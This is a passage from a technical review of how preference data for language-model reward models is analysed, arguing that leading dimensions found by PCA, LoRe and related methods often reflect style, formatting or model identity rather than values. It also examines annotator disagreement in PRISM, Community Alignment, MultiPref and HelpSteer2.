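rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · Gφ(x, y)

The model assigns probability σ(wᵢ · Gz) to a user's actual choice. Training adjusts G and everyone's weights together to make the choices as probable as possible, and each user counts equally however many pairs they labelled. For a new user, Bose and colleagues keep G fixed and estimate only the B weights, so the method can work with very little data per person. In their PRISM experiment, the 643 users in the training group had about four examples each.

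This method, unlike principal component analysis, depends on the labels throughout, because reversing a choice changes the sign of z and therefore the fit. With enough data from the annotators in the two-feature example, it would find the value.

With less training, a reward model's score can still mostly reflect length. If the model's weights start at zero, the first training step moves them in the direction of μ, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. In the example, μ is proportional to (0.9, 1), so the score after this step is proportional to 0.9L + V. Length has slightly less weight than value but varies three times as much, so the score correlates at 0.95 with length and only 0.57 with value. This score already predicts about 70% of choices. Further training would shift weight to value, but stopping early or penalising large weights heavily would leave much of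 the weight on length. The example shows how a model can learn a mostly stylistic score from people who chose entirely on values, although LoRe does not start from zero.

Style has another advantage when users disagree. With only a few basis rewards, LoRe cannot represent every difference between people, and the fit favours the differences that affect the most choices. Suppose that features are uncorrelated and choices are close to even. Replacing everyone's weight on a feature with the average weight then lowers the log-likelihood per pair by about

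⅛ × (variance of the feature across pairs) × (variance of its weight across users)

Suppose again that length has variance 9 and value has variance 1, and that users' weights have a standard deviation of 1 on length and 2 on value. Leaving out the disagreement about value adds 1 × 4 = 4 units of loss, while leaving out the disagreement about length adds 9 × 1 = 9. A model with room for only one of them therefore keeps length, even though people differ more in how they weigh value.

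LoRe does not allow negative weights, so to represent both people who like bullet points and people who dislike them, it needs one basis reward in favour and another against. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on synthetic users with opposing preferences. With a single basis reward, LoRe correctly predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, while their version, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%. With two basis rewards, LoRe reached 88.8%. An analyst who inspected the basis rewards one at a time might count a single disagreement about formatting as two dimensions.

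It is also unclear which basis reward is the "leading" one, because basis rewards are not ordered by variance as principal components are. They are not necessarily unique either. With three basis rewards, each user's preference direction is a weighted average of three vectors, so all the users lie inside a triangle with those vectors at its corners. Any other triangle in the same plane that contains all the users fits their choices equally well, but its corners are different basis rewards. Eldagla and colleagues removed the restrictions on the weights, which made even more solutions equivalent, so they interpret only the shared preference direction and the directions of individual users. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), which builds on LoRe, also describes the learned bases as not inherently interpretable.

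High accuracy would not show what the basis rewards mean, and LoRe's reported accuracy is itself in doubt. Bose and colleagues reported 71% on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model shared by everyone, but according to Eldagla and colleagues, a fault in the released preprocessing affected LoRe's published results.

### The candidate responses determine what an analyst can find

In the two-feature example, length came first because its variance was 9 and the value's variance was 1. Both variances depend on the prompts, the models that write the responses and the instructions those models receive, and annotators have no influence over them.

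PRISM and Community Alignment differ greatly in this respect. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants wrote an opening prompt, received responses from up to four of 21 models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and participants rated two of its responses at each later turn. These later responses were more alike in style and content, and their ratings were closer together.

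Kirk and colleagues instructed all the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not distort preferences. This should have made length vary much less, but the responses still differed in other ways. Extra characters still raised a response's score, as did numbered points and ending on a question. Line breaks lowered it, as did phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though outright refusals lowered it more.

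Together these features explained only 6% of the variance in scores. Style as a whole could explain more, because the regression included only a few features and left out others, such as tone. The 6% also doesn't measure the share of people's choices that these features explain, because some of the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts and from how generously each person uses the slider.

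For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues tried to increase the variance of values instead. They used negatively correlated sampling, in which a single model writes several candidates together, so including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The usual method draws each response independently and relies on randomness for variety, but they found that making a model's word choice more random did not reliably widen the range of values.

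They also ran an experiment that resembles the two-feature example, in which the labels depended on a value by design. GPT-4o compared responses to PRISM's opening prompts and always picked the one closer to a specified value, such as traditional values or an emphasis on economic and physical security. It applied the same rule to three sets of responses. The first was sampled from a single model in the usual way, the second was PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third was sampled from a single model with negatively correlated sampling.

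Zhang and colleagues then trained chat models on each set. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets expressed the value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, which is close to chance. Models fine-tuned on the set made with negatively correlated sampling did so in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o made errors as a judge, agreeing with hand labels 86% of the time on one pair of values and 78% on the other, but it labelled all three sets, so the difference came from the candidates. Using 21 models instead of one gave PRISM plenty of variation in style, as Movva and colleagues found, but too little variation in these values for a chat model to learn them, even when the labels were based only on those values.

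Responses still differ in style when the model is prompted for diverse values. Formatting still had its 48-point effect in Community Alignment, and the way the dataset was built may also add a stylistic difference. In the opening turn of each conversation, three of the four candidates come from the prompt for diverse values, and the fourth is a default response from Meta's Llama model. A model that writes three answers at once may make them shorter than an answer it writes alone, or format them more alike. If an analyst pairs the chosen response with each of the three rejected ones, the default response appears in one of the three pairs when it loses and in all three when it wins. A component that separated default responses from the others could then look like a preference for neutral or balanced answers.

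### Model identity as a hidden dimension

When different models write the two responses, z also contains a difference between the models. Suppose that each model m leaves a typical trace sₘ in the embeddings of its responses, made up of its usual length, tone, layout and readiness to refuse. If model m wrote one response and model n the other, then

z = (difference in content) + (sₘ − sₙ)

When one model wrote both responses in a pair, its trace cancels out, but traces remain when the models differ, and the same few recur across thousands of unrelated prompts. Differences in content vary with the subject and tend to spread over many directions, while differences between the traces of 21 models span at most 20. The traces can therefore account for a large share of the variance in the leading components, even if no single pair looks unusual.

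Most of PRISM's pairs compare responses from different models. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) analysed a version with about 8,000 conversations and 27,200 turns, which yield 57,900 preference pairs. Each turn after the first has two responses, so it can supply only one pair. These later turns supply at most 19,200 pairs, so at least two thirds of the total come from first turns, where the responses are from different models.

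Verhoeven and colleagues studied which properties of a pair make it easy or hard for a reward model to predict. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets, so they could compare how well the model predicted a choice when the pair was in its training data and when it wasn't. They related these results to 84 features of each response, such as complexity, emotion and politeness, and to information about the user and the model that wrote the response.

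In this analysis, the paper describes model identity as the strongest determinant in PRISM, although elsewhere it ranks the gap between the user's two ratings as more predictive of memorisation. The reward models never saw the names of the models that wrote the responses, so they must have picked up on traces in the text. The reward models strongly favoured responses from particular models, broadly the ones that people also rated highly. On unseen pairs, they did much worse when the user had preferred a response from a less popular model. They also predicted less well when the same model had written both responses, so that its identity gave no clue.

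These are associations, and they come from small reward models rather than principal component analysis or LoRe. They do not show that people in PRISM chose responses for their style, since a popular model may be more accurate or more likely to discuss a subject. But a reward model that has learned to recognise the popular model by its phrasing will score that phrasing highly even in responses that lack the qualities people preferred. Similarly, Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied on length more for unseen pairs than for training pairs, where the models had memorised many of the exceptions to the length pattern.

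A dimension based on model identity would be easy to mistake for a value. In Kirk and colleagues' data, an open model called zephyr-7b ranked highly in conversations on controversial topics but not in ones where participants could ask about anything, while Anthropic's claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. A dimension that separated these two models would predict choices for zephyr-7b on subjects such as abortion and for claude-2 on recipes. Someone who read only the controversial conversations might call it "openness to debate", but it would also include every other habit that distinguishes the two models.

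Using a single model, as Community Alignment does, removes this difference between candidates, but the collection procedure can also create differences between users. In that dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs from users who had at most completed secondary school. These users did not differ noticeably from others in their English or the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues had added to include more people with less education. An analyst who extracted a dimension that separated this group might take it for a difference in values between education levels, but could not use the preference pairs alone to rule out a difference between the two waves.

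## What have leading dimensions turned out to be?

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often the leading dimension in preference data is style. Researchers have inspected leading dimensions in a handful of datasets, using different methods and different definitions of "leading". In most of these cases, a style feature ranks at or near the top. But few of the researchers tested whether length or formatting predicted people's choices, and some of the labels came from AI models. None of the cases is a style artifact in the full sense, meaning a dimension given a moral or political name that a later test overturned, because nobody gave the leading dimension such a name.

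### A first component that resembles an older reward score

On RewardBench, principal component analysis matched supervised training while making almost no use of the labels. Luo and colleagues' first principal component scored 73.5% with embeddings from the smaller reward model and 86.9% with those from the larger. An ordinary reward head (the final layer that turns an embedding into a score), trained on the same embeddings, scored 73.3% and 86.2%.

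The likeliest explanation is the reward training that had already shaped the embeddings. As a reward model with weights w₀ trains, the network learns to place responses further along w₀ the more annotators would like them, which spreads the embedding differences out in that direction. Suppose that the differences would otherwise vary equally in every direction, with variance s², and that training adds variance t² along w₀, taken as a unit vector. Then

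M = s²I + t²w₀w₀ᵀ

and the first principal component is w₀, however small t² is. Real embeddings do not vary equally in every direction, so t² would have to be large enough to outweigh whatever else varies.

The results for the larger model fit this explanation:

| RewardBench category | Newly trained reward head | First component |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Chat Hard | 68.4% | about 68.1% |
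| Safety | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 92.3% |

Luo and colleagues report the first component's accuracy in three of the four categories, and its accuracy on Chat Hard can be calculated from its overall average of 86.9%. The component tracks a reward head closely in all four categories, which would be unlikely if it measured some unrelated difference between responses.

Comparing the first component with each model's original reward head would settle the matter, but Luo and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also ran their method on a chat model with no earlier reward training, but report only the accuracy of a weighted mixture of its components (83.0%, against 75.9% for a trained head). It is therefore unknown how well the first component alone does on such a model.

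If the first component is an old reward score, whether it reflects style depends on what the old reward model learned. That could be largely length, as in the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT, or something more useful. Luo and colleagues did not test any component against length or another style feature, and they did not examine the components by hand, because there were thousands of them.

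They did link some later components to named qualities, using a second benchmark with categories such as humour and scientific rigour. With the smaller model, component 9 had the best score for both humour (96.4%) and user-friendliness (79.8%). Picking the best of many components inflates such scores, but not by enough to explain these. Each category has just over 80 examples, and the best of 100 components with random scores would typically reach about 64%, so component 9 clearly picks up something real. But an informal tone could help with both categories, and we can't tell from a high humour score whether a component responds to jokes or to chattiness.

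### Dimensions that a language model proposes

Instead of extracting components and naming them afterwards, some researchers have started from names and worked towards dimensions.

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) told GPT-4o which response the user had chosen in each of 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes and asked it why. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons. GPT-4o then merged similar reasons into 230 groups, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the votes. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%) and relevance (15%). Most votes have two reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

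Vodrahalli and colleagues claim that the 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences, but they apply this figure variously to variation across individuals, the dataset as a whole, and the 4,469 reasons. It may mean that at least one category applies to 89% of the votes. It cannot be the share of reasons covered, because the counts in their tables cover only 2,752 reasons, or 62%. It also does not measure how people differ, because the study did not compare individuals.

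Judging by the names and examples, about five of the 21 categories are stylistic: clarity, conciseness, engagement, organisation, and one called "environment" that is mostly about tone. Thoroughness and humour could be about style or content. Most of the others, such as accuracy, relevance and following instructions, concern the quality of the answer. None is a moral or political value. "Diversity", with 3% of votes, comes closest, but its examples include offering varied options in a response as well as respecting different perspectives.

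The prompt made this outcome likely by directing GPT-4o to give the "most likely stylistic reason(s)" for each choice. GPT-4o did not keep strictly to style, since it cited accuracy for more than a quarter of the votes. Still, a user who rejected a response for its politics could easily have been recorded as preferring clarity. The list's many stylistic categories and near absence of values are therefore only weak evidence that users chose on style rather than values.

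Length may also appear in the list twice. Vodrahalli and colleagues told GPT-4o to phrase every preference as wanting more of something. If GPT-4o called the winner "thorough" when it was the longer response and "concise" when it was the shorter one, differences in length alone would produce two of the four most common categories. Conciseness, at least, does track length, since a chat model's responses became about 60% shorter when the researchers fine-tuned it on the votes in that category. They did not compare either category with the responses' word counts, but others could do so using the annotations they released.

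Vodrahalli and colleagues checked GPT-4o's reasons with people. Fifty raters saw pairs of responses, learned which one most people preferred, and ticked the likely reasons on a list of six options. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that their categories cover over 90% of real human preferences, but the task was too easy to support this. Some of the alternatives came from unrelated conversations. For a question about what cars and computers have in common, one option was a "concise explanation of the sonnet's theme". A rater could reject that without knowing why the original user chose as they did. The check shows that GPT-4o's reasons describe real differences between the responses, which makes them closer to measurable preferences than to expressed ones.

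In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) also have a language model supply the reasons, but they don't tell it what anyone chose. The model lists reasons why someone might pick each of two options, condenses them into a small set of named dimensions, and judges which of two options has more of each dimension. A regression then finds the direction in embedding space that best matches the judgments for each dimension. By default, the researchers prompt the model about preferences in general. They also provide an alternative prompt about the personal values that would lead someone to each option, but they do not report how much the resulting dimensions differ. Comparing the two prompts on the same responses would show how much the dimension names depend on the prompt.

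For chatbot responses, the method produced 15 dimensions: conciseness, structure, actionability, clarity, emotional resonance, depth, descriptiveness, sustainability, community focus, historical context, practicality, efficiency, creativity, authenticity and formality. At least six of these concern how a response is expressed, and only sustainability and community focus look much like values.

The order changes when the dimensions are ranked by how much the responses vary along them. Practicality comes first with 2.5% of the total variance, followed by authenticity (1.8%), community focus (1.5%), structure (0.9%) and clarity (0.8%). Conciseness is not in the top nine. This is the clearest case in which length does not lead, but the analysis used only 50 responses, and no person chose between them. The responses were also drawn at random from the whole collection, so if they answered different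 prompts, some of the variation would be in subject matter.

Practicality also overlaps heavily with the other dimensions. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis, the other 14 dimensions together predict 62% of its variance, which leaves an independence of 0.38. Some of what looks like practicality could therefore be structure, clarity or brevity.

### When no dimension clearly leads

All 15 dimensions together cover only 6.2% of the variance in the response embeddings. Named dimensions were likely to cover less than principal components, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found that even the first few principal components did not dominate. The variance fell off slowly from each component to the next.

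In the reported figures, practicality accounts for 2.48% of the variance, 29% as much as the first principal component, so the first component must account for roughly 8.6%. The same calculation for the top two dimensions puts the second component at about 6.9%. In the example with length and a single value, the first component accounted for 91%.

With so small a gap, the order of the components is unreliable. For normally distributed data, the sampling error of a component's variance λ, estimated from n observations, is approximately

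λ√(2/n)

With λ at 8.6% and n at 50, the sampling error is 1.7 percentage points, about the same as the gap between the first two components. Another 50 responses from the same source could yield a different first component, or one that mixes the two. A large preference dataset would have much less sampling error, but its first component might still be only slightly larger than the second. Readers can't tell whether a leading component stands out unless the analyst reports its share of the variance.

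Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the same method to everyday moral dilemmas, where the two options are actions instead of chatbot responses. The dimensions with the most variance were privacy, informality (settling matters without legal or official procedures) and adherence to tradition, which look much more like values. In an experiment, 153 people each made 20 choices between actions, and the researchers used them to predict other choices by the same person. A model restricted to the ten named dimensions was 8.1 percentage points more accurate than one restricted to ten random directions. Dimensions that resemble values can therefore have the most variance and help predict choices when the options differ mainly in what someone does, but nobody has run this experiment on chatbot responses.

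### The direction that annotators share

Eldagla and colleagues took a more direct approach to what people have in common. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights in LoRe's formula into a shared part w̄ and a personal part δᵢ:

rᵢ(x, y) = (w̄ + δᵢ) · Gφ(x, y)

As before, G produces the basis rewards. The shared preference direction, Gᵀw̄, gives the reward when every personal departure δᵢ is zero. Training penalises a large shared direction and, separately, large personal departures from it. On Community Alignment and PRISM, the personal departures did not reliably improve predictions, so the method's accuracy comes from the shared direction.

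Trained on the real labels, the shared direction predicted 70.5% of held-out choices in a test on 200 Community Alignment annotators, compared with 63.6% for the original head of the reward model that supplied the embeddings. For PRISM, the figures were 63.3% and 59.0%. When the researchers replaced the real labels with coin tosses and retrained, they got an unrelated direction that predicted about 50% of held-out choices.

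To find out what the shared direction in Community Alignment represents, Eldagla and colleagues compared it with 11 concepts. For each concept, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed on that concept, such as one confident and one unconfident, and used the average difference between the paired embeddings as the concept's vector. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between this vector and the shared direction, which is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. To see how large a cosine could arise by chance, they did the same for 10,000 random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, most random cosines fall between −0.03 and 0.03.

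| Concept | Shared direction | Pretrained reward direction | Shared direction with the pretrained one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.252 | 0.070 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.494 | 0.051 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | −0.042 | 0.063 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.408 | 0.048 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.362 | 0.043 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.394 | −0.030 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.457 | 0.023 |
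| Sycophancy | −0.032 | −0.401 | −0.020 |
| Safety | 0.030 | 0.424 | 0.018 |
| Values | 0.030 | 0.444 | 0.017 |
| Creativity | −0.022 | −0.383 | −0.011 |

The shared direction's cosine was larger than chance would explain for seven concepts, from confidence down to factuality. The last column shows what remains after subtracting the part of the shared direction that points along the pretrained reward direction. If ρ is the cosine between those two directions, and a concept has cosine c with the first and h with the second, the new cosine is

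(c − ρh) / √(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is about 0.028, so the subtraction changes little. Factuality falls from 0.035 to 0.023, which is within the range of chance, and repetition also drops out. Confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting remain, and each keeps about four fifths of its cosine or more. For these five, that is evidence against the claim Eldagla and colleagues make when discussing their own figures, that most of the alignment with concepts comes from the overlap with the pretrained head.

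Confidence, fluency and formatting are largely matters of style, so the preferences these annotators shared were partly stylistic. They did not share a preference about length, since word count barely predicted their choices. Helpfulness is a judgment of quality, and diversity could refer to either content or wording.

The "values" concept did not pass the test, but this is weak evidence that the annotators shared no values. Its cosine of 0.030 was only slightly below the 0.035 for factuality, which did pass. Its vector was also nearly identical to the one for "safety" (cosine 0.98), so the test could not have detected a shared value unrelated to safety, such as support for tradition or concern for the environment. Testing for those would require separate vectors.

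### Why a small cosine can hide a large effect

Confidence and formatting may still matter even though the cosines in the table are all small. A cosine doesn't account for how much responses vary along the two directions it compares, so two nearly perpendicular directions can still rank responses in much the same way.

Suppose that embedding differences have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another. The directions (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.995) have a cosine of 0.1. The second direction puts little weight on the first axis, but that axis varies so much that scores along the two directions correlate at 0.71.

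Eldagla and colleagues' results show the same pattern. In Community Alignment, the shared direction and the pretrained reward direction had a cosine of 0.055, but the scores they gave responses correlated at 0.75. The researchers also split the 941 annotators in half and found a shared direction for each half. These two directions had a cosine of 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92 and both predicted choices about equally well. The data determine fairly precisely how the shared direction ranks responses, but they determine the direction itself much less precisely.

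Formatting, with a cosine of 0.053, could therefore have either a small or a substantial effect on the rankings. Scoring the same pairs for formatting and correlating those scores with the shared direction's scores would be more informative, but the researchers do not report doing this. Removing the pretrained direction has a similar limitation. In PRISM, the scores still correlated at 0.55 with the pretrained head's scores after the removal.

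A name that fits a dimension in one dataset may not fit in another. Scores from the shared directions for PRISM and Community Alignment correlated at 0.61, but the PRISM direction predicted only 59.8% of the choices in Community Alignment. The pretrained head predicted more of them, though it was not trained on choices from either dataset.

### A dimension made of brackets and quotation marks

The clearest case of formatting as the leading dimension involves formatting that no annotator saw. Eldagla and colleagues examined LoRe's released code and found that it stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected responses reached the embedding model inside brackets and quotation marks.

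The code punctuated the two responses in each pair differently, which made the preferred one trivial to predict. All the basis rewards converged on the one direction that detected the punctuation, and held-out accuracy was about 98%. After the researchers formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward head, and the basis rewards no longer converged. Testing on new pairs could not have exposed the fault, because the code added the same punctuation to those pairs too.

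An analyst naming this dimension from the original responses would have seen thousands of chosen responses at one end and thousands of rejected ones at the other, and might well have called it "overall quality". Finding the real difference required reading the text exactly as the embedding model received it. The 98% accuracy was also a reason for suspicion, because reward models usually score far lower.

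### Style in the average difference between chosen and rejected responses

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, also look for preference in a chat model's internal activity as it writes, using sparse autoencoders to break that activity into features. For each feature, they measure the share of a response's tokens on which it is active, then average the difference between chosen and rejected responses over similar prompts. They steer the model by weakening features more typical of rejected responses. They found that "discourse and stylistic signals" dominated the features their method changes.

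They estimated these differences from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels, according to Luo and colleagues, came from GPT models. Human preference data was used only to prepare the chat models and some of the autoencoders. The result is therefore mainly about which responses a GPT model prefers, and it may not hold for people.

The method itself may also favour style. Wedgwood and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes that, for a given prompt x, the expected difference between chosen and rejected responses is

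E[d | x] = cΣβ(x)

where d lists the differences in feature activity, β(x) is how strongly each feature affects preference, Σ is the covariance of the features and c is a constant. As with the average difference μ in the example with length and a single value, a style feature that varies a lot and accompanies a preferred quality can therefore score highly without affecting preference itself. In addition, a feature that responds to an informal tone may be active throughout a response, while one that responds to a moral judgment may be active in a single sentence, so counting tokens would favour tone.

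The stylistic signals do not seem to be simply length. Steering made the two Gemma models' responses slightly shorter on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares responses. Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may still be sensitive to style and that their checks do not replace human evaluation.

### The cases side by side

The table adds Movva and colleagues' result for Community Alignment, where the formatting effect was the largest that they found at equal length.

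| Analysis | Data and source of labels | Sense of "leading" | What came first | Test for length or style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | About 550,000 pairs, people and GPT models | Response variation | An unnamed component, possibly an old reward score | None |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Chatbot Arena, people | Most common reason that GPT-4o gave for the choices | Clarity | None, and the prompt asked for stylistic reasons |
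| Wojtowicz and colleagues | 50 chatbot responses, no choices | Response variation | Practicality | None, but conciseness ranked below ninth |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment, people | Shared preference | A mixture that includes confidence, fluency and formatting | Word count barely predicted choices |
| LoRe's original code, as Eldagla and colleagues ran it | People's choices with faulty formatting | Shared preference | Brackets and quotation marks | Accuracy fell from 98% to 59% after correction |
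| Wedgwood and colleagues | UltraFeedback, GPT models | Average difference between chosen and rejected responses | Discourse and style | Outputs on one benchmark did not get longer |
| Movva and colleagues | Community Alignment, people | Shared preference | Bullet points over paragraphs | Effect held at equal word count |

Turning these rows into a percentage would be misleading, because two of them describe the same dataset and the researchers didn't choose their cases to represent preference data in general. The percentage would also depend on what counts as style. Among the four rows based entirely on people's choices, formatting came first in two, LoRe's original code (because of a processing error) and Movva and colleagues' analysis. The number rises to three if clarity counts as style, and to four if confidence does too.

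## Do people disagree about values or about length and format?

Annotators can differ even when most of them share a preference, because some hold it more strongly than others and a few hold the opposite one. A developer who wants to serve people with different values needs to know what these differences are about.

### What annotators disagree about in ordinary requests

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses and could call one slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred each annotator's preference from the gap between the two scores, treating one point as slight and two or more as significant. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses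 and at least one preference was significant. By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. There were significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to list causes of disagreement. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each, assigning each pair every cause that seemed to apply. When the full set of causes had to match, their agreement (Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. On a measure that credits partial overlap, agreement was 0.68 and 0.62. This is moderate agreement, so another team might have found somewhat different shares for each cause.

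| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
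| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. The causes overlap, so the rows add up to more than 100%. In HelpSteer2, the four causes that the researchers class as response style (the first four rows) sum to 108%, and the share of pairs with at least one of them is between 44% and 100%. In MultiPref, that share is between 38% and 82%.

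The samples are also small. Nearly all the shares are multiples of 2%, which suggests that they come from the 50 pairs coded by three people. If so, the 95% margin of error on MultiPref's 38% is about 13 percentage points, and the difference between 20% and 32% for format could easily be chance. The difference for safety is less likely to be chance, because eight cases out of 50 in one dataset and none in the other would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

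The choice of prompts is the most likely reason that safety disputes are absent from HelpSteer2. Both datasets draw mainly on requests from real users, but MultiPref also takes some from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where requests such as the one about physically disciplining a pet are common. People who ask for a recipe or a comparison of two hot pots rarely give annotators a moral question to disagree about, so the absence of such disputes is weak evidence about the annotators' values. Differences in length or layout are also easier for coders to see than an annotator's moral reasons for a choice, which may not show in the text.

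A survey of PRISM's participants, however, found considerable disagreement about the importance of values. Before talking to any model, participants rated how important various attributes of AI responses were to them, from 0 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports figures for seven of these attributes. Ratings varied most for values (a standard deviation of 26 points) and safety (25), and least for helpfulness (14). This is partly because almost everyone rated helpfulness near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for variation. Still, people who differ this much about the importance of values could compare responses to thousands of ordinary requests without that difference ever affecting which response they choose.

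### Telling differences in taste from inconsistency

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, and they reject the common assumption that disagreement is noise. Their coding makes this plausible, since most of the pairs differed in ways that reasonable people could disagree about. But the coding can't prove their conclusion, because an annotator who dislikes long answers can leave the same label as one who clicked carelessly.

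Annotators are often inconsistent with themselves. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite a finding that people changed their answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose that the same held for preference pairs and that everyone had identical tastes, choosing the better response with probability p. Two judgments by one person then conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 25% when p is about 0.85. The probability that four such people fail to agree is

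1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴ ≈ 47%

That is more than the 39% in MultiPref. The comparison is rough, because MultiPref allowed ties and the researchers excluded mild disagreements. But it shows that people can disagree often even if they have the same tastes.

Ordinary reward models do not help identify the contested pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a Bradley–Terry model gave predictions closer to 50% on pairs where annotators had strong opposing preferences. Its AUC, here the probability of ranking a contested pair above an uncontested one, was 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not fix this. A model that predicted both an average reward and a variance for each response did better, at 0.62 and 0.58, so the text contains some information about whether people will disagree.

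To show that annotators really differ in taste, an analyst has to check whether each one keeps the same preference across many pairs of responses.

### Paragraphs, lists and the spread of individual preferences

Community Alignment makes this possible because it records who made each choice, and many annotators judged hundreds of pairs. Movva and colleagues used it to extend their regression for a single feature so that each annotator has a separate slope:

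P(A chosen) = σ(α + βⱼₐ zⱼ + γℓ), with βⱼₐ ~ N(βⱼ, τⱼ²)

The new term βⱼₐ is the weight that annotator a puts on feature j, and ℓ is again the difference in word count. Across annotators, the weights for feature j follow a normal distribution with mean βⱼ and standard deviation τⱼ, so βⱼ measures their average preference and τⱼ measures how much they differ. Statisticians call this a random-slopes model.

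Annotators' slopes would differ even if everyone had the same taste, because each slope is estimated from limited data. The researchers therefore fitted a regression for each annotator and combined the results with a method that separates real variation between annotators (τ) from estimation error. Across features, the estimates of τ correlated strongly between two versions of this method and between separate halves of the annotators.

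The five features with the largest spread were:

| Feature | Average weight β | Spread τ | Implied share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafted text in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions, without turning to ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
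| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical detail | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

The last column gives the share of annotators whose weight has the opposite sign to the average. If the weights are normally distributed, this share is Φ(−|β|/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For paragraphs, the rounded figures give 19%, and Movva and colleagues report 18%. An annotator one standard deviation above the average has a weight of 0.05 and barely cares about the format, while an annotator one standard deviation below has a weight of −0.79 and strongly favours lists.

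These annotators therefore disagree most about formatting. The variance in their preferences about paragraphs and lists is almost four times that for the second-ranked feature, which also concerns layout. The other three features are much closer to values. Responses that mentioned sustainability had a low average win rate, probably because the mentions were irrelevant, but the size of the penalty varied with annotators' politics and country.

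The size of τ depends on the responses as well as the people. Movva and colleagues measure each weight per standard deviation of the feature, so if responses hardly differ in some value, its spread will be small even when people disagree deeply about it. The table also does not include length. The regression uses word count only as a control, and the researchers do not report how much annotators differ in their preference for length.

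Adapting predictions to each person's taste in this one feature produced the small gain mentioned earlier, up to 1.1% in AUC. The researchers fitted a common model to annotators with fewer than 100 judgments. For each of the others, they adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using between 1 and 16 conversations. When they had only a few conversations, choosing those in which the responses differed most in format helped. The gain was measured on conversations that weren't used to adjust the weight, so the taste persists across conversations.

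### A search for personal directions that finds none

Eldagla and colleagues used the same dataset to ask a broader question. The personal departures in their Reward Basis Decomposition can reflect any consistent difference between people that the embeddings capture.

These departures did not measurably improve predictions. On Community Alignment, setting them all to zero lowered held-out accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with variation of ±0.19 points between runs. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

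The researchers checked whether their own method could have produced this result. A penalty on large departures might have suppressed real differences, but removing it brought no gain. Some people might have labelled too few pairs, but there was no gain among the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. The researchers also held 60 people out of training and learned a departure for each from a small number of choices. Compared with using the shared direction alone, this lowered accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points with 5 pairs per person and by about 0.5 with 50 pairs, evidently because the departures were fitting noise.

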